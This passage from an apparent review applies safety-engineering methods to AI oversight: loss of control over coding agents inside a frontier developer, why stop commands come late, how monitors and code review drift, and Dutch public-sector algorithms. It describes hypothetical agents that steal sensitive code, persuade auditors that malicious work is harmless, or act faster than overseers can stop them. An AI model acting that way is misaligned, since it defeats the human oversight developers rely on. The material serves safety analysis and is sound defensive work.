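The organisational remedies have much less evidence behind them. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, but neither they nor Mitchell and colleagues tested whether it helps with coding agents. Rotation also has a drawback, because a fresh reviewer knows less about the code. Planted errors are more promising as a measurement, since they would let a team estimate its own d(n) and notice when it falls. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff rather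 than to fix their working conditions.

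## AI agents deployed inside a frontier developer

The companies that build coding agents also use them on their own software. These agents may work on the code that trains or evaluates the next model, or on the tools that monitor agents. A bad change that gets through review can therefore weaken the checks on later changes.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses the use of AI agents inside a frontier developer with three safety engineering methods (STPA, STECA and FRAM). It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI's changes to a company's code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, a company could lose control for an afternoon because its reviewers were overwhelmed, even if the agent had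 no hostile aim. Some other researchers use the term only for a permanent loss of human oversight.

### A developer assembled from public documents

Carlucci and colleagues studied a hypothetical developer, which they based on documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on laws such as California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. They gave it substantial safeguards and asked what could still go wrong. People review the agents' code before it joins the shared codebase, and approve commands not on a permitted list. Automated monitors read the agents' sessions and pass a small number of cases to human analysts. At least some agents run in sandboxes, which restrict what they can reach, and employees can report worrying behaviour.

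A combination of several companies' safeguards may be stronger than any single company's. The documents also describe how work is supposed to be done ("work-as-imagined"), so the study cannot show how reviewers behave when they are busy.

Carlucci and colleagues decided against estimating the probability of a loss of control. No catastrophic case has occurred from which to calculate a rate, there is no agreed way to divide the path to such an event into steps, and tests of a model's tendency to misbehave are still immature. They also rejected bow-tie analysis, which the infusion pump team had used, because it needs an identifiable event at the centre of the diagram, and a gradual loss of control over months may not have one.

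### STPA: losses, hazards and constraints

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) has four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists the ways each control action could be unsafe, and works out why each unsafe action might happen.

The study lists six losses for the developer: intellectual property, adherence to its ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over its infrastructure or codebase. Carlucci and colleagues excluded harm to the public because they thought that combining it with losses to the company would make the analysis too diffuse. A regulator would have to start from a different list. For example, when a model is stolen, the company loses intellectual property, but the public may care more about what the thieves do with the model.

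Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than seven to ten hazards at this stage, and advise against using the word "unsafe" in them, since the purpose is to specify what unsafe means. The study has eight:

- The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- The agent's output enters the codebase without effective independent checking.
- Only automated components filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a person.
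- The safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy.
- The agent works on a problem beyond those for which the company has validated it.
- The agent acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene.
- The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it.
- The company depends on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier state.

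Some of these are closer to causes than to hazards. Leveson and Thomas say a hazard should describe the whole system, not its individual components, so that the analyst doesn't settle on one cause too early. "The company cannot reverse a harmful change in time" would fit that guidance better than a statement about the agent's permissions.

The analyst then turns each hazard around to get a constraint. If the hazard is that aircraft fly too close together, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum distance. Further constraints cover what must happen if the first one fails. For safeguards that do not match the model, the study has three:

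1. The safeguards must always match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy.
2. If they do not, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to work that they can cover.
3. If a loss has already occurred, the company must halt the model, audit everything it did in that period, repair the harm, and keep it halted until the safeguards have passed a new validation.

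Under the second constraint, a company can detect a mismatch only if it keeps measuring both the model and the safeguards, which many safety plans might not do. Tests of the model's capabilities therefore remain necessary.

### STPA: the control structure and unsafe control actions

The study's control structure has three controllers, from top to bottom: a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. All three ultimately control the company's codebase. The engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or stop it. The oversight team can also stop it, or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The agent controls the codebase by writing code and running commands, and is itself controlled by people.

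These are seven control actions in all. For each one, the analyst considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. The oversight team's stop command gives these results:

| How the action could be unsafe | The stop command |
|---|---|
| Not given | The team does not stop an agent that is producing harmful output |
| Given when it should not be | The team stops an agent that is working normally |
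| Too early, too late or out of order | The team stops the agent after it has already produced harmful output |
| Ended too soon or continued too long | No entry |

A needless stop can leave the codebase in a broken state if it halts an agent halfway through an operation. In one of the study's scenarios, a false alarm can also make staff less willing to give or obey the next stop command.

The last row applies only to actions that continue over time, and Carlucci and colleagues left it empty for all seven actions. This looks like an omission in at least one case, because a restriction on an agent's permissions continues over time, and an engineer could lift it before anyone had fixed the problem that led to it. An earlier study, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), does include an unsafe duration, in which a team keeps a deployment shut down long after it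 has dealt with an incident.

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, the explanations of how an unsafe action or a hazard could come about. Carlucci and colleagues followed the procedure in Thomas's *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2024), which divides them into four classes:

- The controller has correct information but makes the wrong decision.
- The controller's information is wrong, late or missing.
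- The controller gives the right command, but it does not get through.
- The command gets through, but the process does not respond as expected.

A language model produced about 250 scenarios, which the researchers checked, and a separate instance of the model then grouped them into a few dozen general types. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using a model this way can skew which scenarios receive attention, and that the result is a set of candidates, not a complete list. The method is also a mild case of their seventh hazard, because a language model helped list the ways people could lose control of language models. Checking the model's scenarios can remove bad ones, but it is much less likely to reveal ones the model missed.

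### Why a stop command can come too late

Suppose a company wrote its procedure for stopping an agent when agents worked for a few minutes at a time and an engineer watched the screen. It then introduces a model that works alone for hours. The procedure still works as written, but its safeguards no longer match the model, because the delays it allows were acceptable only for the old one. The oversight team now gives the stop command after the harmful output already exists. A stop is in time only if:

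time to notice + time to decide + time for the command to take effect < time until the harm is done

Carlucci and colleagues highlight two explanations for a late stop, each of which lengthens one term on the left. In the first, a warning waits in a queue or gets lost on its way to the team. In the second, the team knows it must act, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. Their full list also includes a warning buried among routine alerts, which lengthens the time to notice. Another scenario shortens the right-hand side, because automated systems have already picked up the harmful output and passed it on.

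Suppose an agent makes a harmful change one hour into a four-hour session, and two hours later an automated process carries the change into other systems. The monitors examine the session after it ends, which is how the study describes monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI. An analyst sees the case about 30 minutes later, 3.5 hours after the change. If the analyst then needs an hour to get approval, the stop command comes 4.5 hours after the change and 2.5 hours after it spread. These times are invented except for the 30-minute delay, which the study takes from OpenAI's published account.

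By then the session is over, and it is too late to stop the agent. The team can only reverse the change and look for everything that depended on it. Faster analysts would save part of the half hour, while monitoring during the session could save up to three hours. The company could also slow the agent down or hold back its output until the overseers catch up, as the study's constraint on speed requires. Either would reduce the productivity the company wanted from the agent.

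For its most autonomous agents, the assumed developer also has sandboxes or classifiers that can block a single action before it happens. The example shows a weakness only in the stop command, so an analyst would have to examine these other controls before concluding that the harm would occur.

The study's table links the late stop to excess permissions, unchecked output and mismatched safeguards, but omits the hazard that fits best, an agent that acts faster than its overseers can intervene. A developer who used the table to find which control actions threaten the corresponding safety constraint would therefore miss the late stop, the most obvious one.

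### STECA: looking for missing controllers in the documents

STPA needs a fairly detailed design. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) can be used earlier, when a project has only a concept of operations, which is a written description of who will do what. Fleming developed it at MIT in *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015). Fleming and Leveson applied it in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (2015) to an American plan in which software would calculate each aircraft's path from gate to gate. They cite a defence industry estimate that 70 to 80% of the decisions affecting safety are made at the concept stage, when changes are still cheap.

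The analyst searches the text for the parts of each control loop: the controller, the means by which its commands take effect, the process it controls, and the feedback it receives. Any missing part counts as a finding. The analyst also checks whether someone holds each safety responsibility and whether controllers that share a process coordinate.

AI developers do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the public documents. They identified 15 controllers and listed 21 control relationships in a table, marking parts as absent where the documents did not provide them. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents are fairly detailed about monitoring, code review and access controls. In those areas, most of the gaps concern whether a control is adequate, such as whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of changes. The documents contain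 much less about who sets policy and coordinates the controls.

Four actions have no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model can access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing or restricting a model, or moving its work to a weaker but more trusted one
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

California law requires the risk assessment, the summaries and the incident reports, so outsiders have particularly good reason to expect these to have a named owner.

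The documents describe sandboxes, access controls, lists of permitted commands and automated security tests, but do not specify who writes and updates the rules that each one enforces. Code reviewers examine one change at a time, so they would probably not notice if small exceptions made the rules much looser over a year.

The last pattern is an imbalance of authority. An executive-level safety officer can approve the temporary internal deployment of a model before its audit is complete. Carlucci and colleagues found no counterpart with the authority to scale back deployment, although their own table also gives the safety officer general decisions about scaling, including restrictions on the scope of deployment. No one is named as having the power to pause or restrict a model that people are already using, which is the power that matters most in an emergency.

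When a STECA analysis of a planned air traffic control system finds no controller for an action, the designers may not have chosen one yet. An AI company is already operating, so it may have an owner for every one of these actions but not have published who they are. Carlucci and colleagues make this point and present the gaps as a list of what developers should disclose. If the owners exist, a developer could provide much of this information quickly.

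### FRAM: four ways in which working controls can weaken

FRAM traces how ordinary variation in linked activities can combine into a bad outcome, even when no control is missing. The study's model has four main activities. A developer gives the agent a task and submits the result, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated tests decide whether to accept the result, and monitors examine the session. Two background activities provide the computing infrastructure and set the policies.

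The decision to accept the code depends on the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules and the monitors' risk score. Because the monitors work after the session, their score may arrive when the code is already in use, so the reviewer relies on the other three. Carlucci and colleagues describe four patterns in which activities combine to make the company lose control, even though each activity stays within its acceptable range.

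The first is correlated drift. Over several months, staff grant more permission exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the volume of code grows. Each adjustment is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressures to work faster and deal with fewer false alarms. Rasmussen described this drift, but an AcciMap cannot represent it.

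Layers of defence are most useful when they miss different things. Suppose that three checks each miss 10% of harmful changes. If their misses are independent, one harmful change in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check drifts to missing 20% and the misses remain independent, eight in 1,000 get past. But if the company has relaxed all three checks for the same kinds of work, they may miss the same changes, and as many as 200 in 1,000 could get past. A manager who looked at each check separately would see a 20% miss rate in both of these last two cases.

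In the second pattern, the company replaces its model overnight. The monitors and alert thresholds were set for the old model, so the agent can immediately do things the safeguards don't cover. The authority to deploy a model before its audit is complete makes this more likely. This pattern is the easiest of the four to notice because the company knows the date of the change and can schedule new monitor tests for it.

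The third pattern develops through the codebase. Agents read existing code, tests and documentation as context for new work, and what they write becomes context for later tasks. After enough cycles, agents have largely set the standard for what looks normal. If they consistently overlook some kind of error, the tests they write may overlook it too.

The fourth pattern concerns the explanation an agent attaches to its code. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code matches it, instead of judging the code independently. This can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time, so a lighter workload would not remove the problem. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, extra information improved people's decisions, but that information was not the agent's argument for its own work. A company could test for this pattern by hiding the explanation from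 some reviewers until they had recorded a first judgement.

Carlucci and colleagues discarded two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic under the assumed safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. This gives some reassurance that they did not uncritically accept what the method and the language model helping them apply it produced. However, FRAM is meant for observed work, and they observed none. The data on habituation among code reviewers are consistent with declining scrutiny, but nobody has shown that the four patterns occur inside a frontier developer.

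FRAM treats technology as predictable and people as variable. AI agents vary as much as people do, so the researchers overrode that assumption. They kept the assumption that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions. This would not hold for an agent that strategically deceived its overseers, because the agent would choose its behaviour in response to their checks. None of the four patterns requires such an agent, so they are relevant to today's ordinary coding work. But a company that had dealt with all four could not conclude that it was safe from a deceptive agent.

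### Two earlier studies of the same problem

Mylius assumed instead that the agent might be trying to cause harm. The study examined a sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might steal sensitive code. Other researchers had designed the safeguards, in which a weaker, trusted model and a second copy of the agent both look for suspicious work, and a human auditor examines the worst cases.

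Mylius listed 18 hazards and traced one, the transmission of sensitive data to outsiders, through four unsafe control actions. In one, the team responsible for the safeguards detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown. The technology has worked, and the causes of the delay are organisational: managers want to finish a high-priority project, the team persuades itself that extra monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown. In another, software orders the agent's memory to be cleared between tasks, but a bug prevents this and nothing confirms whether it happened. The operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem, because their signal did not show whether the valve had moved. In a third, the agent persuades the auditor that malicious work is harmless.

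Testing the agent or the monitoring model would not reveal the managers' reluctance to shut down. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss, but does not claim that only STPA could find them. The study did not compare STPA with a group of experts working without it, and it examined only a sketch of a safety case, so the extra causes do not show how much STPA would add to a finished one.

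Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) took a more general approach in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They started with the simplest useful control loop, in which people supervise a system that contains an AI while it operates. For each part of the loop, they listed how the characteristics of AI could cause a loss of control. Analysts can use the resulting table as prompts when they study their own system.

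Some of the entries concern the AI, such as having goals that differ from those its designers intended, or behaving well only while it is being tested. Others concern the supervisors. They may know they should switch the system off but be unwilling to because the organisation's income or essential services depend on it. They may also take a period without accidents as proof that a precaution was unnecessary, and drop it too soon. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a formal procedure for managing changes, since control often weakens long before anything goes wrong.

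The researchers tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads the chats of terrorism suspects and flags bomb threats. People check samples of the flagged and unflagged messages. In one scenario, a supervisor adds a term for the agent to look for, which unexpectedly makes it worse at recognising other threats. Someone who checked only whether the agent now flagged the new term would think the update had worked. The researchers found the table straightforward to apply, but they had written both the table and the example.

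Their simple loop leaves out much of what happens inside an AI developer. They excluded teams of AI agents, AI controllers, people who deliberately undermine control, and the managers and regulators above the supervisors. In the study by Carlucci and colleagues, by contrast, the agent controls the codebase and an oversight team supervises the engineer's work with the agent.

All three studies identify a shutdown that comes too late. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because analysts using STPA must consider whether each command could come too late, so anyone who includes a stop command will find a late one. The groups were also not independent, since Fillingham worked on both later studies and both groups thank Mylius for advice. The studies' explanations for the delay are more informative, because the method does not supply them. They include commercial pressure, slow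 procedures, late warnings and dependence on the system, and each needs a different remedy. For example, a faster alert would not help a security team whose managers overrule it.

### What a developer would have to measure

None of the three studies gives the probability of any scenario. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately did not rank their hazards, because a ranking based on public documents would give a false impression of precision. This leaves a developer with several dozen scenarios and no guidance on where to begin. Only someone with access to a company's incident records and review data could rank them.

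They suggest figures that would show whether controls are weakening over time:

- the share of agent activity that the monitors cover
- the time from an alert to an intervention
- the volume of agent-written code compared with the number of people available to review it
- the quality of a sample of reviews
- the number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandbox rules.

Current rules mostly require developers to publish frameworks, which can show that a control exists but not whether it still works a year later. Some of these figures could help an attacker, so Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and give the full data in confidence to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. With two years of these figures, an auditor could check for correlated drift, which nobody outside the companies can do now.

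### Putting one agent in charge of safety

Carlucci and colleagues' loss scenarios include an organisational weakness, diffusion of responsibility, in which each controller assumes another will deal with a problem. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in teams made up entirely of AI agents, and what prevents it.

In their main task, agents built software that decides whether to treat or discharge intensive care patients who may have sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test included 100 patients, 28 of them septic, so the software had to treat at least 27 to meet the first goal. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445, so the agents had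 to decide which goal to sacrifice.

Either a single agent did all the work, or a project manager agent divided it among eight others. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of them, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

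A second task was to build a system that recommends news articles, which involved a tradeoff between increasing views and limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer that had tested only single agents could not have predicted how teams would behave, and even one that had tested teams on one task could not have reliably predicted their behavior on the other.

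The researchers then changed how the teams were organised. The table gives the average improvement over the ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models:

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all the agents | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
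| Safety lead and specification together | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the finished system and could change any file to fix a problem, including other agents' work. In the sepsis task, telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, nor did having the agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming a lead and writing a specification together was the most dependable remedy. It more than closed the average gap in the sepsis task but closed only about two-thirds of the gap in the news task.

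To find out why, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to test the complete system on real data, to discover the harm, or to try to fix it once they had discovered it. They tended to stay within their assigned part, which is usually what a developer wants from an agent. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but only 16% in the news task, where the result was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation of the sepsis result but explains at most a small part of the news result. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangements caused the improvements, but they only observed the testing and fixing, so the explanation is less certain.

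A higher safety score shows that a team gave more weight to safety, not that it built a better classifier, because software that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, at $4,000 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent as the standard because they regard its choice as that of a well-informed and aligned decision-maker. All the models came from Anthropic, which also employs two of the four researchers and funded the work through its fellowship programme.

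For a developer that already runs teams of agents, appointing a safety lead is easy to try and test. The experiment provides less support for naming owners among a company's human staff, where the public documents do not assign anyone the power to pause a model. Unlike human staff, the agents had no careers or managers to consider, and their safety lead could change anyone's work. In the late shutdown that Mylius described, the security staff knew about the theft but lacked the authority to stop it.

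## Government algorithms mapped with the people involved

Carlucci and colleagues worked from documents published by AI companies. Some governments also publish descriptions of their algorithms, in lists called algorithm registers. In one Dutch city, researchers drew a control structure from a register entry, asked municipal staff, ombudsman staff and campaigners to correct it, then used the result in an STPA. Much of the case for analysing a benefits office this way comes from the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the state wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters.

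### Dobbe's argument about institutions

Dobbe argues that improving the model alone cannot make a public algorithm safe. Harm also depends on what officials do with the algorithm's output, what the law allows and whether the person affected can object, so the analysis has to include the institution. In predictive policing, for example, a fairness correction to the model's output does not change where officers patrol. If they already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they make more arrests there, and those arrests become training data for the next model.

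Dobbe's main public-sector example is the childcare affair, which he compares with Leveson's four requirements for a controller. The authorities could act on families, but they relied on illegitimate data about them. Their model of the process omitted the effects of a false accusation on a family's finances and health, and they had no safeguard against making one. Dobbe argues that if designers had included those effects, they would have seen the need for a constraint against unjustified accusations and for a working right of appeal.

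In January 2022, Dobbe also wrote that AI systems had clearly played a central role in the harm. The official inquiries support this claim less well than they support the argument about institutions.

### The childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance. According to *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the scheme's problems began with the law. In 2004 the Council of State advised the cabinet to include a hardship clause for exceptional cases. The cabinet refused because it wanted the benefits office to run like a machine, and parliament passed the law without a general hardship clause.

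If a parent had not paid the full personal contribution, or a signature was missing, the office demanded the whole year's benefit back. The law did not explicitly require this. In 2009 the state's own lawyer recommended judging each case individually and thought the office might be able to reclaim proportional amounts, but said the strict reading could also be argued. The office chose the strict reading and defended it in court. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld it until October 2019. Its rulings encouraged the office to continue and left it less room to change course.

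Political pressure increased in 2013, after the news media reported that a Bulgarian gang had defrauded the benefits system. The office received €25 million for extra checks and had to earn it back every year by preventing wrongful payments. When investigators suspected a childcare provider, the office sometimes stopped payments to all the parents who used it before examining their individual cases. It also labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from a repayment plan they could afford. Officials later reviewed a sample of these labels and found that 94% were unjustified by current standards.

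Another part of this system was the risk model, which the office used every month from April 2013 to November 2019 to choose which new or changed applications for childcare and rent benefits its staff should check. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and gave each new one a score from 0 to 1. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model in 2020. Its report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* found that caseworkers could not see why the model had selected a case. One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch, which the authority judged discriminatory. The office removed this indicator in 2018 because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors.

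*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits agency, examined how much of the harm came from the model. The model had selected nearly 93,000 applications, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of them. Of the more than 80,000 people involved, about 5,500 are officially recognised victims of the affair. The agency compared 1,200 files the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign that caseworkers had treated the model's selections more harshly. For childcare benefit, the comparison group was people checked because they received large amounts. Excluding files chosen because the applicant was a known victim, 146 of 500 people selected by the model were recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the other group.

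The agency was investigating itself, although two outside professors reviewed the design and results. It sampled equal numbers of files for each outcome, so the comparison cannot show whether the model's selections led to cuts more often. It also did not assess whether the selection was fair. Even so, the similar numbers suggest that the rules applied after selection caused most of the harm. A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly, but the parents it selected would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule.

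The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government promised each affected family at least €30,000 (DutchNews, *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal*, 2021). A second inquiry, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed the legislature, the executive and the courts, and warned that the underlying patterns remained.

### A register entry and eight participants

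The Dutch national register is meant to help citizens, their advocates, the media and supervisors find out which algorithms the government uses. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined an unnamed city's register, which lists 18 algorithms in use and two retired ones. From it, they chose to study Avola, which the city rates as high risk. Avola applies the written rules of welfare law to an applicant's data and advises a caseworker, who decides whether the person is eligible. Unlike the childcare model, it does not learn from past cases.

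The entry lists Avola's data sources, the legal articles it applies, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure. It also records that the city has assessed the risks to data protection and fundamental rights, but for each assessment it contains only the word "Yes".

Eight people took part in the study. Three municipal employees worked on algorithm governance, and a fourth, the product owner, managed Avola. Two worked for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city. The other two came from civil society groups, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation. The study had five stages:

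1. The researchers interviewed the four municipal employees.
2. They drafted a control structure from the register entry, internal documents and the interviews.
3. In a first workshop, the four outsiders discussed what they expected from the register and how to improve it.
4. Two municipal employees and the four outsiders attended separate three-hour mapping workshops. After a short example of STPA, each person spent 40 minutes marking up a large print of the draft and answering 11 questions, such as what was missing. They then compared notes for another 40 minutes.
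5. The researchers merged the six marked-up maps and completed the STPA themselves.

### What the participants added to the map

At the bottom of the merged map, a citizen applies for welfare and a caseworker decides with Avola's advice. An outside contractor, Bizzomate, develops the software and receives incident reports from it. The product owner and the register team report to the aldermen, who answer to the city council. The interior ministry and the two houses of parliament are above the council. Complaints and legal challenges follow other routes on the map.

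Much of this was absent from the register entry:

| Participants | What they added | What they asked |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal staff | The aldermen, who commission Avola and use the risk assessments to decide whether to approve it, and the political bodies above them | Few questions, since they mainly supplied details |
| Civil society groups | Complaints through the data protection authority, the EU's AI Act, the civil courts and the ombudsman | Who took part in the assessments? Do they still apply to the current version of Avola? To whom does the contractor answer? |
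| Ombudsman staff | Youth support organisations and counsellors who help citizens | Do citizens know which data Avola uses? What happens if the data are out of date? |

The researchers used the map to trace hazards from one person to the next. One hazard is that people cannot see how Avola reached its advice. If a government database contains old information about an applicant, Avola could wrongly find the person ineligible, and the caseworker may assume that software which applies the law must be right. A civil society participant pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers make decisions. They may be short of time and may have to justify any disagreement with Avola to quality control staff.

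If the caseworker accepts the advice, the applicant loses the benefit and may complain, but the complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody compares complaints, the city will not notice that several people have had the same problem, and the contractor will not receive a request to fix it. An ombudsman who takes up the case may ask how the programmers turned the law into rules, but the fundamental rights assessment mentions "legal tests" without describing them. Anyone who goes to court will need evidence of error, but the assessment gives no error rate and describes errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

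This sequence is hypothetical, and de Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. They reasonably conclude that the register alone would not have revealed such scenarios. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the participants. An ombudsman employee raised the problem of old data, but the researchers discovered the missing error rate by reading the assessment, and the caseworker's excessive trust was already well known from other research. To measure what the participants added, a second team would have needed to do an STPA with the same documents but no workshops. Dobbe also co-wrote the study, so it was not an independent test of the approach.

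### Who was left out

No welfare applicants, caseworkers or developers took part. The researchers left out developers because they were mainly interested in the register, and they chose ombudsman staff and civil society groups partly because both already act on citizens' behalf. The product owner gave an interview but did not mark up a map. The account of how caseworkers treat Avola's advice is therefore work-as-imagined, and a few interviews with caseworkers could have tested it.

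The ombudsman's staff added the least and had the most doubts about the method. One pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. The staff's job is to find out how a decision affected someone, and they can't learn much about that from a diagram of institutions. In the childcare affair, parents and their supporters wrote to the social affairs minister about the huge repayments in 2013 and 2014, years before the government admitted the scale of the problem. Dobbe warns that system safety methods can impose power relationships and wants vulnerable people to take part, but in this study their representatives took part instead.

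### Whether a map changes any decision

De Troya and colleagues do not report that the maps led to any change in Avola or its register entry. They value mapping partly for the questions it leads people to ask one another. They also cite earlier research which found that keeping a register encourages organisations to take stock of their algorithms and risks.

The childcare affair suggests that an accurate diagnosis may not be enough. In 2017 the national ombudsman reported that the tax administration had been disproportionately harsh to several hundred families. Ministers and senior officials regarded this as an isolated case for nearly two more years. Responsibility was also split between the finance ministry, which ran the benefit, and the social affairs ministry, which set the policy. In 2014 finance officials proposed recovering only the unpaid contribution. Their state secretary agreed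 and was willing to raise it with the social affairs minister, but he forgot and the officials did not remind him. A control structure could have shown that two ministries controlled the same process, but one of them would still have had to act.

Managers shut down the risk model in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). A map is more likely to have an effect if it reaches someone who can shut down a model or impose a fine, or if the city names a person who must respond to each gap.

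### Can "hazard" cover unfairness and lost rights?

A wrongly refused benefit can easily count as a loss. De Troya and colleagues list three losses: a citizen is denied eligibility, the system's performance deteriorates, or a citizen cannot contest a decision. The second is closer to a cause, because worse performance matters here mainly when it leads to wrong decisions. The third shows that a loss can be the denial of a right. Designers can prevent the office from stopping a benefit before anyone has examined the parent's case, much as they can prevent a reactor from running without cooling water.

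Unfairness between groups is harder to fit into STPA, because it appears only across many decisions and someone has to judge which differences are justified. The data protection authority found that distinguishing applicants by nationality was not proportionate to the purpose, but STPA has no test for proportionality. A right can also be violated without any further harm. For example, the authority ruled that the office had unlawfully kept records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, although the risk model never used them.

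The result also depends on who chooses the losses. After 2013, the Dutch government treated fraud as the loss to prevent. An analyst who started from that loss alone could have followed every step of STPA and recommended more checks and faster stops.

### What a technical audit would add

An audit of the childcare model's selections would have shown that it selected some groups disproportionately often, a pattern that no workshop could measure. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), the junior finance minister, reported that single people, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those selected from 2014 to 2019. An annex, *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, shows that 86% of all applicants had a partner, compared with 23% of those selected.

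Avola should be easier to test because it applies fixed rules. Legal experts could prepare several hundred cases with known answers and count how many the software gets wrong. This could reveal an incorrectly coded legal article, which participants could not see on a map. It would also supply the error rate missing from the city's assessment.

Auditors need access to the model, however, and in November 2021 the government told parliament that it could not hand over the childcare model in readable form, according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2021). An audit limited to the model's selections would also have missed other uses of its scores, whereas an analyst drawing a control structure would have asked where else the scores were used. The government later acknowledged that officials had used the scores for purposes other than choosing applications to check, contrary to what it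 had told parliament a few months earlier (Tweede Kamer, 2022). The accounting firm PwC later found that the use of the scores in partnerships with other bodies had not directly led to benefit cuts.

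## How reliable the methods are

In most of the cases so far, one team applied a method once. A second team might have drawn a different AcciMap of the Tempe crash, or listed different hazards for the AI developer, in which case the findings would depend partly on who did the analysis. Researchers therefore test whether different analysts, or the same analyst on two occasions, reach the same result (reliability) and whether that result is right (validity). A reliable method can still be invalid, because its users may all make the same mistake.

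Few studies test how reliable these methods are. *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* (Salmon, Read and colleagues, 2020) explains that participants often have to do a long analysis twice, experts have to prepare something to compare it with, and the scoring for one study took more than six months.

### Scoring one analysis against another

Most of the tests use a scheme from signal detection theory, in which researchers compare an analysis with a reference. The reference is another person's analysis in a test of reliability and usually an expert's in a test of validity. For example, if the task is to decide which causes of an accident influenced which others, a link in both analyses is a hit (H), a link only in the reference is a miss (M), a link only in the analysis being tested is a false alarm (FA), and a possible link in neither is a correct rejection (CR).

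The hit rate is H ÷ (H + M), and the false alarm rate is FA ÷ (FA + CR). Neither is enough alone, since an analyst who drew every possible link would have a hit rate of 100%. The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four counts:

MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) ÷ √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

The agreement coefficient is 1 when the two analyses match completely, about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, and −1 when they disagree on everything. Researchers in this field usually call 0.2 weak, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 strong.

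In the following invented example, two analysts each draw 20 links and have 10 in common. The columns differ only in the number of possible links.

| | 100 possible links | 1,000 possible links |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 10 | 10 |
| Misses | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms | 10 | 10 |
| Correct rejections | 70 | 970 |
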